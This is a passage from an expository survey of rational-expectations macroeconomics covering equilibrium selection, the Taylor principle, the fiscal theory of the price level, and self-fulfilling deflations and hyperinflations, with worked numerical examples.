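Feasibility excludes other paths, such as those on which the stock of machinery would eventually fall below zero. This argument usually requires the original nonlinear model, because the linear equations approximate it only near the normal level.

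A root count can be stricter than the transversality condition it stands in for. If wealth grows by 3% a year and people discount at 5%, the present value of that wealth shrinks toward zero, so the condition allows this path. A count that uses 1 as the cutoff excludes it. King's slides mention the same issue for roots of exactly 1, which economists generally treat as stable because what matters is growth relative to the discount factor.

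Sims also points out that transversality usually limits a person's total wealth, so individual assets can grow or shrink exponentially as long as the total satisfies the condition. A program that requires every variable to stay bounded may therefore report a unique solution when the theory permits many. He proposes checking whether each large root affects a quantity that the theory restricts, which counting alone cannot show.

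Sometimes nothing in the model rules out explosive paths. Many models start from plausible equations for demand and prices, without deriving them from anyone's plans, and so have no transversality condition to apply. Deriving the equations from optimal plans doesn't always rule out these paths either. McCallum notes that theorists have found price-level bubbles in monetary models where people optimise over an infinite horizon. Prices can rise ever faster without making anybody's real wealth explode. King's slides list less formal reasons for discarding such paths, including that the data an economist wants to explain do not explode. This may justify using the bounded solution to describe a particular period, but it doesn't show that the other paths are impossible, and it gives little guidance about an untried policy.

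### Where the root count and the MSV rule disagree

The two rules usually select the same solution when exactly one is bounded. McCallum (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Determinate and MSV Solutions in Linear RE Models*, proves that they always do so for one-variable equations of the form

y(t) = a E[y(t+1)] + c y(t−1).

The root that goes to zero as c does is always the smaller of the two, so if only one root is stable, it must be that one. The rules also agree in larger models if the effects of lagged variables are weak enough.

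They can disagree when there are several variables. McCallum constructs an example from two separate equations:

y₁(t) = −0.4 E[y₁(t+1)] + 1.5 y₁(t−1)

y₂(t) = −1.5 E[y₂(t+1)] + 0.2 y₂(t−1).

The equation for y₁ has roots of −3.555 and 1.055, so all its paths explode. The equation for y₂ has roots of −0.83 and 0.16, so it has infinitely many bounded solutions. The rank condition fails while the equations are separate. McCallum links them with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02, which hardly changes the roots, but the system now satisfies the rank condition. It has two unstable roots and two jump variables, so there is exactly one bounded solution, which uses the roots −0.83 and 0.16. The MSV solution uses one root from each original equation, 1.055 and 0.16, and explodes.

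In the bounded solution, if y₁ was one unit higher last period, y₂ must move by about 450 units in the opposite direction, because it can influence y₁ only through the tiny links. In the MSV solution, y₂ moves by about 0.01. Stability in this example therefore depends on people expecting y₂ to react enormously to a variable that barely matters for it. The only apparent reason for them to expect this is that all other expectations lead to an explosion.

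The MSV solution can also explode when the variables affect each other strongly. In another of McCallum's examples, where they do, the roots are −2.70, 1.09, −0.94 and 0.48. The bounded solution uses the two smallest in absolute size, −0.94 and 0.48. As McCallum shrinks the coefficients on lagged variables toward zero, the root that starts at 1.09 falls below the one that starts at −0.94 in absolute size and continues to zero. The MSV solution therefore uses 1.09 and 0.48, so it explodes. McCallum suggests asking which solution people could learn, and does not claim that the MSV solution would prevail in such cases.

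These examples strengthen McCallum's objection that an economist who keeps only stable solutions cannot find out which policies destabilise the economy. He called the stability criterion largely "self-defeating" for this reason in 1999.

The root count is less circular than this suggests, because it can also show that no bounded solution exists. In the money-demand model, both roots are unstable at μ = −10, so the count shows that such a strong reaction to past inflation is incompatible with stability. Unlike the MSV solution, it does not describe what would happen instead. The objection is more serious for the linked equations, because an economist who counts roots would conclude that the system is stable, while one who uses the MSV rule would conclude that it explodes.

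McCallum reports the defence that Olivier Blanchard and Stanley Fischer gave in their 1989 textbook. They recommended assuming that the economy takes the stable path, even if nothing in the model rules out the other paths, unless the economist is studying bubbles. For models with many stable paths, they worked on the assumption that the conditions required for this do not occur in practice. This is a reasonable convention for studying an economy already known to be stable, but it does not answer McCallum's objection, which concerns policies whose effects are still unknown.

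### A selection rule added to the equations

Okano (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods*, makes this convention explicit. DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models are the standard large models in macroeconomics. He separates the model's equations, the way expectations feed back into outcomes, and the rule that selects one of the self-consistent solutions. The Blanchard–Kahn condition is part of the selection rule.

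"Indeterminacy" in the software's output therefore means that the stability rule accepts more than one solution, and "no stable solution" means that it accepts none. The equations can still have solutions in the second case. With the matrix [1.2, 0.2; 0.1, 1.2], for example, any starting share price leads to a path on which expectations are correct, but all these paths explode if k is not zero.

Whelan's (2025) lecture notes, *Models with Rational Expectations*, illustrate the choice with the equation *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *a* E[*y*(*t*+1)]. An economist can solve it forward, so that *y* depends on expected future values of *x*, or backward, so that *y* depends on past values and forecast errors. Both solutions and mixtures of the two are correct, and economists choose which to use based on the size of *a*.

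When the stability rule fails to select a solution, an economist can add a criterion, such as the smallest variance, to choose among the model's existing solutions. Another option is to add a government budget constraint that determines the price level, but this changes the model and therefore the set of solutions. The two responses are easy to confuse. Okano emphasises that neither shows which path an actual economy would follow. Identifying that path requires further assumptions about how people learn or coordinate, or about which policies they find credible.

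Okano also explains why widely used solvers written in different programming languages produce the same responses to shocks to within about one part in a hundred million. They all apply the same stability rule to the same matrices. Their agreement is good evidence that the programmers made no mistakes, but no evidence that the rule selected the right solution, since none of the programs tried another one.

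The separation is less sharp when a transversality condition excludes every explosive path. The bounded solution then follows from people's plans, and counting roots is only a convenient way to find it. Okano believes this holds for the standard monetary model whenever the count gives a unique solution. That seems too strong for inflation, because price-level bubbles can survive in models with optimising households. An economist who discards explosive inflation needs another reason, such as what the central bank or government would do if inflation began to accelerate.

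## Designing policy so that one bounded path remains: the Taylor principle

A central bank's interest-rate rule is one of the equations in a monetary model, so the bank can change the model's roots and therefore the number of bounded solutions. The Taylor principle requires the bank to raise its interest rate by more than one percentage point for each lasting one-point rise in inflation. In the New Keynesian model, the standard framework for studying monetary policy, this leaves exactly one bounded solution. The principle is named after John Taylor, whose 1993 rule for American monetary policy had a response of 1.5. Economists still dispute whether the principle really excludes the other solutions, and whether data can show that a central bank follows it.

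### Deriving the principle from two equations

Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, reduces the argument to two equations. Lenders require a constant real return r, plus compensation for the inflation they expect:

i(t) = r + E[π(t+1)].

The central bank sets the interest rate according to current inflation:

i(t) = r + φπ(t).

Here i is the nominal interest rate, π now stands for inflation, and φ is the strength of the bank's response. The target for inflation is zero. Since both equations give the same interest rate,

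E[π(t+1)] = φπ(t).

If φ is 1.5, inflation of one point today requires people to expect 1.5 points next period, 2.25 the period after, and almost 58 after ten periods. Only a path that starts at zero stays bounded. If φ is 0.5, inflation of one point leads to an expected half point and then a quarter, so every starting value is compatible with a bounded path. Today's inflation is twice what people expect for tomorrow, as in the earlier example with coin tosses, and sunspots can disturb inflation in every period. A fixed interest rate, with φ equal to zero, also allows sunspots. Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace pointed out in 1975 that an interest-rate target leaves inflation undetermined.

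In root-counting terms, inflation is a jump variable and φ is the root. Zero inflation, the MSV solution, solves the equation for every value of φ. The Taylor principle therefore matters only to someone who thinks the belief-driven solutions might occur.

With a constant real return, a higher nominal rate is possible only if people expect more inflation. A response above one therefore makes every deviation grow, and inflation is supposed to start at zero because any other start leads to an explosion. In the usual account of monetary policy, by contrast, higher interest rates reduce spending and bring inflation back down. Cochrane cites Robert King's observation that a response below −1 would work equally well. A bank that cut its rate by two points for each point of inflation would produce ever wider swings between inflation and deflation, again leaving only one bounded path.

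### The condition when policy affects output

In the New Keynesian model, firms change their prices only from time to time, which allows the central bank to influence real returns and spending. Let x be the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and measure all the variables as deviations from normal:

x(t) = E[x(t+1)] − σ(i(t) − E[π(t+1)])

π(t) = βE[π(t+1)] + κx(t)

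i(t) = φ_π π(t) + φ_x x(t).

In the first equation, people postpone spending when the expected real interest rate is high. The second is the Phillips curve: firms raise prices faster when output is high or when they expect more inflation. The number β, slightly below one, discounts the future, and κ measures the effect of output on prices. Output and inflation can both jump, so exactly one bounded solution requires two unstable roots. If the bank's responses are not negative, this happens when

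κ(φ_π − 1) + (1 − β)φ_x > 0.

The condition is the Taylor principle applied to the long run. Suppose inflation stays one point higher forever. The Phillips curve then implies that output is (1 − β)/κ percent higher. The bank responds to both changes by raising its interest rate φ_π + φ_x(1 − β)/κ points, and the condition requires this sum to exceed one.

If β = 0.99, κ = 0.05 and σ = 1, with rates measured per quarter, a lasting rise in inflation of one percentage point raises output by 0.2%.

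| φ_π | φ_x | Value of the condition | Size of the roots | Bounded solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 1.04 and 1.04 | One |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.95 and 1.11 | Infinitely many |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.005 | 1.005 and 2.06 | One |

In the last row, the response to output makes up for the weak response to inflation. Michael Woodford concluded more generally in his 2003 textbook that a large enough response to either variable is sufficient.

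Meyer-Gohde and Tzaawa-Krenzler (2025), in *Informational Inertia and the Taylor Principle*, trace this conclusion to a disputed feature of the Phillips curve, that permanently higher inflation permanently raises output. They examined models in which prices react slowly because firms have old or imprecise information. In these models inflation eventually has no effect on output, so the long-run Phillips curve is vertical. Robert Lucas's 1973 model is a simple case, because output rises only when inflation is higher than people expected. People expect a lasting deviation of inflation, so the output gap is zero and the bank's response to output does not add to the change in the interest rate. The response to inflation alone must therefore exceed one. The policy in the last row of the table leaves one bounded solution if the sticky-price model is right, but infinitely many if one of these models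 is.

### Estimates of the Federal Reserve's response

American inflation was high and erratic in the 1970s and fell after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1979. Clarida, Gali and Gertler (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, tested whether a change in the policy rule could explain the difference. They estimated a rule in which the interest rate moves gradually toward a level that depends on expected inflation and output. To separate the Fed's response from other influences, they used only the variation in inflation and output that earlier interest rates, inflation, output, commodity prices and money growth could predict.

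*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports that, in the version Clarida and colleagues published in 2000, the response to inflation was 0.83 before Volcker, with a standard error of 0.07, and 2.15 afterward. When they put both rules into a simple model of the economy, the earlier rule allowed self-fulfilling fluctuations and the later one did not. Sunspots might therefore have contributed to the instability of the 1970s.

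Vansteenberghe reviews the next quarter-century of research on this claim. In 2004, Thomas Lubik and Frank Schorfheide estimated a complete New Keynesian model. They allowed both parameter values that give one bounded solution (the determinate region) and values that give many (the indeterminate region), and calculated how strongly the data supported each region. They found that policy before Volcker fell in the indeterminate region and policy after 1982 in the determinate one. They acknowledged that this result could be sensitive to errors in the model. For instance, if the model omits a real source of persistence, sunspots may appear to explain that persistence.

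Athanasios Orphanides objected that statisticians revise their figures for years, so a regression on today's figures relates past decisions to numbers that nobody had at the time. Using the Fed staff's own forecasts, he found a strong response to expected inflation both before and after 1979. He blamed the inflation of the 1970s on policymakers who reacted too strongly to an output gap that they had misjudged. Jean Boivin also used real-time forecasts but let the response change gradually, and found that the response to expected inflation was weak only in the later 1970s. An average over the whole period before Volcker hides this difference.

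Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko argued in 2011 that raising the interest rate by more than one point per point of inflation might not have been enough. When average inflation is high, firms know that inflation will soon erode the prices they set, so they give more weight to their expectations of the future. With average inflation of 6%, a central bank that responded only to current inflation would have to raise its rate by almost ten points per point of inflation to exclude self-fulfilling fluctuations. They concluded that the Fed had probably satisfied the Taylor principle before Volcker, but that the economy had still been open to such fluctuations.

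That result depends on how firms set prices. Bhattarai, Lee and Park (2013), in *Price Indexation, Habit Formation, and the Generalized Taylor Principle*, studied another sticky-price model with positive average inflation. They proved that a long-run response above one is necessary for a single bounded solution in that model, and that it is also sufficient under mild further restrictions.

Whether a deviation stays bounded also depends on beliefs about future policy. Suppose that φ is 0.9 in the two-equation model, but people think that a stricter policy may return and that any deviation will vanish when it does, like a bubble that can burst. If the weak policy survives each period with probability 0.95, a deviation of 1 must become 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, when the policy survives, so it fades. If the probability is 0.8, the deviation must become 1.125, and it grows for as long as the weak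 policy lasts. The deviation therefore stays bounded only if people think the weak policy is likely enough to survive each period.

Troy Davig and Eric Leeper calculated in 2007 that, with Lubik and Schorfheide's estimates, the 1970s were determinate if people expected the weak policy to end within about five years and the strict one to last long enough. Roger Farmer, Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha found additional bounded solutions where Davig and Leeper's condition seemed to exclude them. Davig and Leeper answered, in their *Reply to "Generalizing the Taylor Principle"*, that these solutions came from a different model, with special restrictions linking behavior to the outside shocks. Jean Barthélemy and Magali Marx later considered all bounded solutions and found that satisfying the Taylor principle in every policy regime is neither necessary nor sufficient for uniqueness. On their calculation,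 the 1970s were indeterminate only if people believed the weak policy had a probability above about 0.93 of surviving another period, and we can't tell from the published estimates what people believed.

Even the stronger response after 1979 is uncertain. Sophocles Mavroeidis re-estimated the rule in 2010 with methods that remain valid when the data contain little information, and found that the plausible responses after 1979 included values both above and below one. He suggested that successful policy may itself cause this uncertainty, because if it removes sunspots and keeps expected inflation steady, little variation is left from which to measure the response. He also warned that imprecise estimates do not prove that policy was successful.

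More recent estimates are favorable to the Fed. Cardamone (2026) divided US data into four regimes, by whether inflation was above or below target and output was above or below potential, and found that the Taylor principle holds in all of them. Like the earlier regressions, however, these estimates measure how interest rates and inflation moved together on the path the economy actually took.

### Why observed data may not reveal the response

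Cochrane argues that this actual path cannot reveal φ, because the bank's response to a deviation matters only on paths that never occur. To see why, add a disturbance z to the rule, which stands for anything else that affects the bank's decision, such as a financial crisis:

i(t) = r + φπ(t) + z(t).

If a fraction ρ of the disturbance survives into the next period, the fundamental solution is

π(t) = −z(t)/(φ − ρ).

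Inflation then has the same persistence as the disturbance, so people expect ρπ(t) for next period and the interest rate is r + ρπ(t). A regression of the interest rate on inflation estimates ρ, the persistence of the disturbance, and φ does not appear. With ρ = 0.7, three very different policies can produce the same observation:

| Response φ | Disturbance z | Inflation | Interest rate minus r |
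|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | −1 | −0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.7 |

An economist can observe only the last two columns. The regression coefficient is 0.7 in each case, although two of the policies satisfy the Taylor principle and one violates it. Past values don't work as instruments, because they are correlated with the disturbance if it persists and don't predict current inflation if it doesn't.

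The coefficients in larger models mix more influences, so the estimates of 0.83 and 2.15 do not measure only persistence. Cochrane argues that the basic problem remains, because to identify φ, an economist has to assume that the bank would react to inflation leaving the desired path in the same way that interest rates follow inflation in normal times.

Economists who replied to him accept his logic but change the assumptions. Vansteenberghe reports that Julio Carrillo showed in 2008 that the response can be identified when inflation or consumer habits have their own inertia. David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Stanley Zin showed the same in 2013 by restricting the form of the disturbances. Carlos Carvalho, Fernanda Nechio and Tiago Tristão argued in 2021 that the bias is small in practice, because policy disturbances account for little of the variation in inflation and output. But the direction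 of the bias depends on assuming that the response is above one, so their argument cannot establish that it is.

In 2025 Jordi Galí, who helped produce the estimates of 0.83 and 2.15, made a point similar to Cochrane's. He wrote that if the bank's rule refers to a desired path for inflation, the Taylor principle concerns only departures from that path, which an econometrician does not observe.

Surveys offer a partial way around the problem. Forecasters differ in the inflation and interest rates they predict, so economists can estimate the rule that forecasters believe the Fed follows, including under conditions that never arise. These beliefs matter because expectations exclude a path in the model. Michael Bauer, Carolin Pflueger and Adi Sunderam found that the perceived response to inflation rose in 2022 after the Fed began to raise rates, which suggests that people learned the rule from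 its actions. They caution that the perceived rule may differ from the Fed's own. A further limitation is that the surveys cover ordinary conditions, while the threat in the model concerns inflation that keeps accelerating.

### The explosive paths that remain

Cochrane's other objection is that the threatened explosive path can be as valid as the one with zero inflation. He describes an economy in which households plan over an infinite future and the government adjusts taxes to keep the real value of its debt constant. As with the price-level bubbles mentioned earlier, accelerating inflation then satisfies the transversality condition, because that condition limits only real wealth.

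Woodford answered that people have little reason to expect such a path. Inflation would leave the target by even a small amount only if they expected it to move ever further away, and a locally unique path may be enough to coordinate their expectations. Cochrane regards this as a weak foundation for a theory of the price level. In the model, the central bank will certainly always raise its interest rate by more than any rise in inflation, and real returns never change. He argues that anyone who believed this should expect hyperinflation after a deviation, and that if this forecast seems absurd, it is because the model does not describe the actual central bank.

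Other economists add an emergency policy. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff, for example, suggested in the 1980s that a government could back its currency with a commodity if inflation became extreme. Cochrane distinguishes between ending an inflation and excluding it from the start. Suppose inflation reaches 60%, and the government then fixes the price level by exchanging money for gold. The interest rate falls to r, prices stop rising and markets clear throughout. People could have predicted all of this, so the episode is still a rational expectations solution.

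The path disappears only if some step along it is impossible. With φ = 1.5, the bank could insist on an interest rate of r plus 90 points when the rate under the gold standard must be r. No rate satisfies both, so no equilibrium exists in that period, and people cannot consistently expect the path that leads there. Cochrane doubts that people believe a government would do this when it could end the inflation without the contradiction. He accepts that a promise to restore the original price level would coherently exclude the path, but not that people now expect this of governments.

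Economists disagree about whether better-designed policies avoid this problem. Angeletos and Lian (2022), in *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, credit Marco Bassetto, and Andrew Atkeson, V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe, with policies under which an equilibrium always exists after a deviation. Cochrane objects that Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe's proposal still relies on one period in which the interest-rate rule conflicts with a rule for money growth.

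In *The Incredible Taylor Principle*, Neumeyer and Nicolini (2025) reach a conclusion close to Cochrane's. They show that the principle determines inflation only if one also assumes that inflation stays bounded and that the equilibrium is locally unique. Only the rule's limiting behavior matters, so data cannot show whether the principle holds. They also find the principle strongly time inconsistent, so a central bank would not want to keep its promise when the time came.

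The criticism weakens the Taylor principle as an explanation of why inflation takes the value it does. It doesn't show that raising interest rates is a poor way to reduce inflation, because that depends on how real interest rates affect spending, and the threat doesn't depend on that effect.

### The fiscal theory of the price level

The fiscal theory of the price level obtains uniqueness from government debt. In the model discussed above, taxes adjust to support whatever price level occurs. Economists call such a policy Ricardian. Under the fiscal theory, the government sets its surpluses, the taxes it collects minus its spending other than interest, without regard to the price level. The price level must then satisfy

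debt due / price level = present value of expected surpluses.

If debt with a face value of 100 is due and the expected surpluses are worth 100 units of goods, the price level is 1. If bad news reduces the surpluses to 80, the price level must rise to 1.25. At any lower price level, bondholders would consider themselves richer than future taxes justify and try to spend more, which would push prices up.

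Cochrane compares this with the valuation of shares. The equation for debt also has an unstable root, but here a real quantity would explode. If the price level were too low, the real value of the debt would grow without limit, which the transversality condition rules out. He considers this the crucial difference from the Taylor principle, because households themselves have a reason to avoid the explosive path.

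In the two-equation model, the interest rate determines expected inflation but not the surprise in each period. Fiscal news determines that surprise, so even a fixed interest rate is compatible with a unique price level. A response above one would usually be harmful, because it would make any inflation caused by fiscal news accelerate. The theory therefore combines independent surpluses with φ below one, an arrangement that Leeper in 1991 called active fiscal and passive monetary policy.

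The fiscal theory can also exclude solutions that survive an aggressive interest-rate policy. Khorrami describes equilibria in which output is volatile in recessions because people expect it to be. No conventional Taylor rule removes these equilibria, but the fiscal theory does, however sticky prices are. A rule that responded to risk premia, the extra return investors demand for bearing risk, could also remove them, but not when interest rates have a lower bound.

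Critics regard the fiscal commitment as another threat, to let the government's budget fail if prices take the wrong value. Cochrane replies that the commitment works through ordinary demand for bonds, but he concedes that data cannot in general distinguish the two theories. If prices rise and surpluses turn out lower, taxes may have adjusted to the new price level, or prices may have risen because people foresaw lower taxes. Choosing between the theories again depends on what governments would do in circumstances that don't occur.

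### Removing sunspots with imperfect memory

Angeletos and Lian remove the sunspot solutions without any such commitment. They treat the New Keynesian economy as a game between successive generations of consumers. Each generation decides how much to spend partly by predicting how much the next will spend, because future spending affects its income and inflation. In a simplified version without changes in fundamentals, spending c satisfies

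c(t) = δ × the average expectation of c(t+1).

The number δ exceeds one when the central bank violates the Taylor principle. A sunspot can then affect spending forever if everyone remembers every past event. Suppose δ is 1.25 and a sunspot raises spending by 1 today. Today's consumers will spend that much more if they expect an effect of only 0.8 tomorrow, tomorrow's consumers will respond by 0.8 if they expect 0.64 the day after, and so on. Each generation responds to an irrelevant event because it expects the next generation to respond.

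Now suppose that some memory is lost each period, so that only a fraction (1 − λ)^k of consumers know about an event k periods earlier. Consumers who do not know about the sunspot expect no effect from it. The average expectation therefore falls, and the actual effect tomorrow must be larger to sustain the same spending today. If a(k) is the effect after k periods, then

a(k+1) = a(k) / (δ(1 − λ)^k).

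With λ = 0.05, the effect shrinks to about 0.55 after five periods. From then on, fewer than 80% of consumers remember the event, and the effect must grow. It rises back above 1 after ten periods and is close to 200 after twenty. No bounded solution can contain such a response, so the initial effect must be zero.

The same argument leaves only the MSV solution for any positive λ, however small, and for any interest-rate policy, including a fixed rate. This gives McCallum's choice a justification based on what people know, which his own procedure lacked. The argument also leaves no role for the fiscal theory in selecting a solution. Fiscal policy has to be Ricardian, since the MSV solution already determines the price level.

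Memory has to disappear completely in the long run. If a fixed fraction of people always remembered, sunspot solutions would survive whenever δ exceeded one divided by that fraction. With δ = 1.25, a permanent share above 80% would be enough. Literal forgetting may seem an odd assumption, since statistical offices keep records for decades. Angeletos and Lian respond that the important question is whether today's consumers can count on distant generations to react to the same irrelevant event.

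Past inflation and output pose a harder problem, because people can observe them and they carry traces of old sunspots even if everyone has forgotten the sunspots themselves. Angeletos and Lian's main result assumes that people don't observe these outcomes. They prove two further results that let people observe them, but these need different frictions. In one, each person sees past outcomes with their own error, and in the other, people immediately forget a small part of the fundamentals. Markets or other public signals might still restore enough coordination to bring the sunspots back, and Angeletos and Lian leave open whether public debt could do so. Their method also requires some price stickiness.

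Bassetto (2024), in slides on their paper, notes that the Taylor principle and the fiscal theory both depend on expectations about the distant future, and asks whether people would find such distant strategies credible or even understand them. Imperfect memory turns this weakness into an argument for uniqueness, because an endless chain of beliefs breaks when its distant links become unreliable.

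The Taylor principle still has a purpose in this account. Even on the one remaining path, consumers can overreact to noisy public news, and a stronger policy response to inflation reduces how much each person's spending depends on everyone else's. Angeletos and Lian consider this role closer to Taylor's original idea than a threat to let inflation explode. Their result covers only bounded paths near a given steady state, so the central bank or government still has to commit to keeping inflation within some limits to exclude hyperinflation.

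## Checking for other solutions far from the steady state

A root count applies to a linear approximation of a model, which is accurate only near one steady state, a point at which every variable can stay constant. In a linear model, a path that leaves this neighborhood keeps moving away, so discarding unbounded paths leaves only those that stay nearby. But a path in a nonlinear model can leave one steady state and settle at another. The root count at the first steady state doesn't cover such a path, even though the path is bounded and people's expectations along it are correct. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (1999), in *The Perils of Taylor Rules*, showed that a policy satisfying the Taylor principle normally creates a second steady state, because interest rates cannot fall below zero.

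### Two steady states under one interest-rate rule

Suppose that lenders require a real return of 1% and the central bank aims for inflation of 2%. The bank moves its rate by 1.5 points for each point by which inflation misses the target, but it cannot set a negative rate, because people would hold cash instead of lending at a loss. In percent, the rule is

i(t) = max(0, 3 + 1.5(π(t) − 2)),

where max stands for the larger of the two numbers. The interest rate must also equal 1 plus expected inflation, so

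E[π(t+1)] = max(−1, 2 + 1.5(π(t) − 2)).

Inflation can stay at 2% forever, with an interest rate of 3%. It can also stay at −1%, with an interest rate of zero, because falling prices then give lenders the same real return of 1%. The table shows a path that starts just below the target.

| Period | Inflation (%) | Interest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 2.24 |
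| 6 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 8 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.00 | 0 |

Each interest rate equals 1 plus the next period's inflation, so the path satisfies both equations throughout. It reaches the low steady state in nine periods. A path that starts at 1.99% takes 15, and every other path that starts below 2% ends there too. Infinitely many paths therefore lead from near the target to a liquidity trap, in which the central bank can no longer stimulate the economy by cutting its rate.

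Each root count is correct only for solutions near its own steady state. Near 2%, the root is 1.5, so exactly one solution stays close to the target. Without the floor on interest rates, the path from 1.9% would fall forever, and the ban on explosive paths would exclude it. With the floor, the path stops at −1%. Near that point the root is zero, as with any fixed interest rate, so sunspots are possible. For example, a coin toss each period could determine whether inflation is −0.5% or −1.5%, which gives the average of −1% that a zero interest rate requires.

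The MSV criterion doesn't single out one solution either, because constant inflation of 2% and constant inflation of −1% are both free of lagged variables and sunspots. Both are points where the same curve crosses the diagonal, much like the founder's three self-consistent forecasts.

There would be a second steady state with other numbers too. Just below the target, a central bank that follows the Taylor principle sets a lower rate than lenders require. As inflation falls further, the rate lenders require eventually falls below zero, but the bank's rate can't. Somewhere in between, the two rates must be equal again, unless the bank raises its rate sharply as inflation falls, which Benhabib and colleagues consider implausible. A tax on holding money would lower the floor on the bank's rate but wouldn't remove the second steady state. If the floor were −1%, the second steady state would be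 at an inflation rate of −2%.

Even a sharp rate increase might not exclude the downward paths. If the bank returned its rate to 3% whenever inflation was zero or less, the low steady state would disappear. But inflation could still fall from 1.9% to −0.56%, as in the table, and then return to 2% in period 9. This path is also bounded and correctly expected.

Benhabib and colleagues found similar paths in a model with sticky prices for a wide range of plausible parameter values. In some cases, inflation settled into a permanent cycle around the target instead of falling into the trap. They warned that inflation can fluctuate near the target for a long time before it reaches the trap. An economist who estimated the policy rule from such data might conclude that the economy was stable. In the example above, a regression over the first eight periods would show a response of exactly 1.5.

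Woodford's argument that people have little reason to expect ever larger deviations is less persuasive for these paths than for hyperinflation, because these paths don't require anyone to expect anything extreme. Cochrane asks why it would be unreasonable for people to expect 1% inflation and a slow decline toward zero if they can reasonably expect 2%.

### Hyperinflation with a constant money stock

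There is no second steady state above the target to stop inflation from rising. Inflation that starts at 2.1% reaches 7.8% after ten periods and continues to accelerate. Christiano and Takahashi (2019), in *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, point out that under an interest-rate rule, such a path requires the government to make the money stock grow ever faster too. Even a fixed money stock might not prevent hyperinflation, as Obstfeld and Rogoff (1983) showed in *Speculative Hyperinflations in Maximizing Models*.

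People in their model value money because it makes payments convenient. Money is worth this convenience today plus its discounted purchasing power tomorrow. Let m be the real value of a constant money stock. To give an invented example, suppose that people discount the future by a factor of 0.95 and that each unit of purchasing power provides convenience worth 0.30 − 0.25m, which is higher when money is scarce. Then

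m(t) = (0.30 − 0.25m(t)) m(t) + 0.95m(t+1).

The real value of the money stock, m, can stay at 1 forever. But if it starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.43 after ten periods and 0.04 after twenty. The price level, which is 1/m here, rises from 1.1 to 2.4 and then to 25, although the government has printed no money. People still hold money because its greater convenience makes up for the purchasing power it loses. Paths on which prices fall forever are not solutions, because the real value of the money stock would grow without limit and households would prefer to spend some of it.

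Obstfeld and Rogoff found that preferences alone could rule out hyperinflation only if people without money were infinitely badly off, so that no amount of goods could compensate them. They considered this unreasonable, since money only reduces the difficulties of barter.

A small guarantee works better. Suppose the government promises to exchange each unit of money for 0.01 units of goods, or 1% of its normal value. The price level then cannot exceed 100, because nobody would sell money for less than the government pays. On the path above, the price level would have to reach about 110 in period 25. Since it cannot, money must be worth more in period 24 than on that path, and so also in period 23 and every earlier period, which leaves only the constant price level. The guarantee works even if people think there is only a small chance that the government will honor it.

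Cochrane objected that everyone might sell their money to the government in the same period and then stop using it, so that money would become worthless after all. Obstfeld and Rogoff, who made the original argument, reply in *Revisiting speculative hyperinflations in monetary models* (2021) that the guarantee would still hold in the following period, so anyone who had kept some money could sell it for at least the guaranteed value. Cochrane's outcome therefore also requires assuming that money is useless to a person if nobody else holds it.

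This answers the objection within their model, where the convenience of money doesn't depend on how many people use it. Actual money is useful largely because others accept it, so the case for the guarantee also depends on their practical arguments. They note that merchants would have no reason to refuse something the government will buy, and that a government can insist on its own currency for the payments it makes and receives.

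Their model assumes that the government will keep its promise. In the example, doing so would cost at most 1% of the normal value of the money stock, which makes the promise easier to believe. A central bank with a positive inflation target would need a different guarantee, because ordinary inflation would eventually raise prices to any fixed ceiling. A limit on how far prices can rise also does not rule out the downward path to the trap, and Obstfeld and Rogoff accept that several stable solutions may remain in monetary models.

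### Policies that would exclude the trap

The path to −1% also requires the government to raise taxes enough to keep its debt sustainable as falling prices increase the debt's real burden. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2000), in *Avoiding Liquidity Traps*, propose that the government commit not to raise taxes that much. It could let its total liabilities, money and bonds together, grow by 2% a year whatever happens to prices. Liabilities of 100 would then reach 269 after 50 years. Their present value would be 61 and falling at the target, where the interest rate is 3%, but 269 and rising in the trap, where the interest rate is zero.

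Households in the trap would therefore own wealth they never planned to spend, which violates the transversality condition. This rules out the path, as in the fiscal theory of the price level. The policy works if liabilities grow at a rate between the two steady-state interest rates, here 0% and 3%.

In this example, even a balanced budget is enough to rule out the path from 1.9%. If taxes just cover the interest on the bonds, total liabilities stay at 100. On that path, their present value falls to about 85 by period 8 and then stays there, because the interest rate is zero.

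Another proposal is to switch from the interest-rate rule to steady money growth, say 1% a year, when inflation falls too low. Benhabib and colleagues show that whether this works also depends on fiscal policy. If taxes always adjust to keep the debt sustainable, the switch makes matters worse, because a self-fulfilling deflation can continue even while the money stock grows. The switch succeeds if the government sets the path of its bonds in advance, without regard to prices. If deflation continued, households would then hold more and more real money that no future taxes offset. All these policies exclude the trap only if people believe that the government would leave its budget unsustainable, a kind of threat that Cochrane doubts.

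Christiano and Takahashi describe a central bank that commits to following the Taylor rule while inflation stays within a certain range, and to switching to a money-growth rule if inflation leaves it. A firm that expects other firms to raise prices sharply also expects a high interest rate now and low inflation soon afterward. The resulting high real interest rate would cause a recession and reduce costs, so the firm would do best to set a low price. Since all firms reason this way, the high inflation doesn't happen.

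Output is fixed in Cochrane's model, so this response cannot occur there. Christiano and Takahashi therefore answer his objection that nothing pushes inflation back, but people still have to believe that the bank would cause a recession if necessary. The permitted range must also be wide. If it contained only the target, as in the proposal by Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe, tiny pricing errors by a few firms could accidentally trigger the switch.

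McCallum defended standard practice without any such commitment. In *Inflation determination with Taylor rules*, he proposed excluding explosive inflation, arguing that people could not learn to expect it.

### Assuming a latest date for the trap to end

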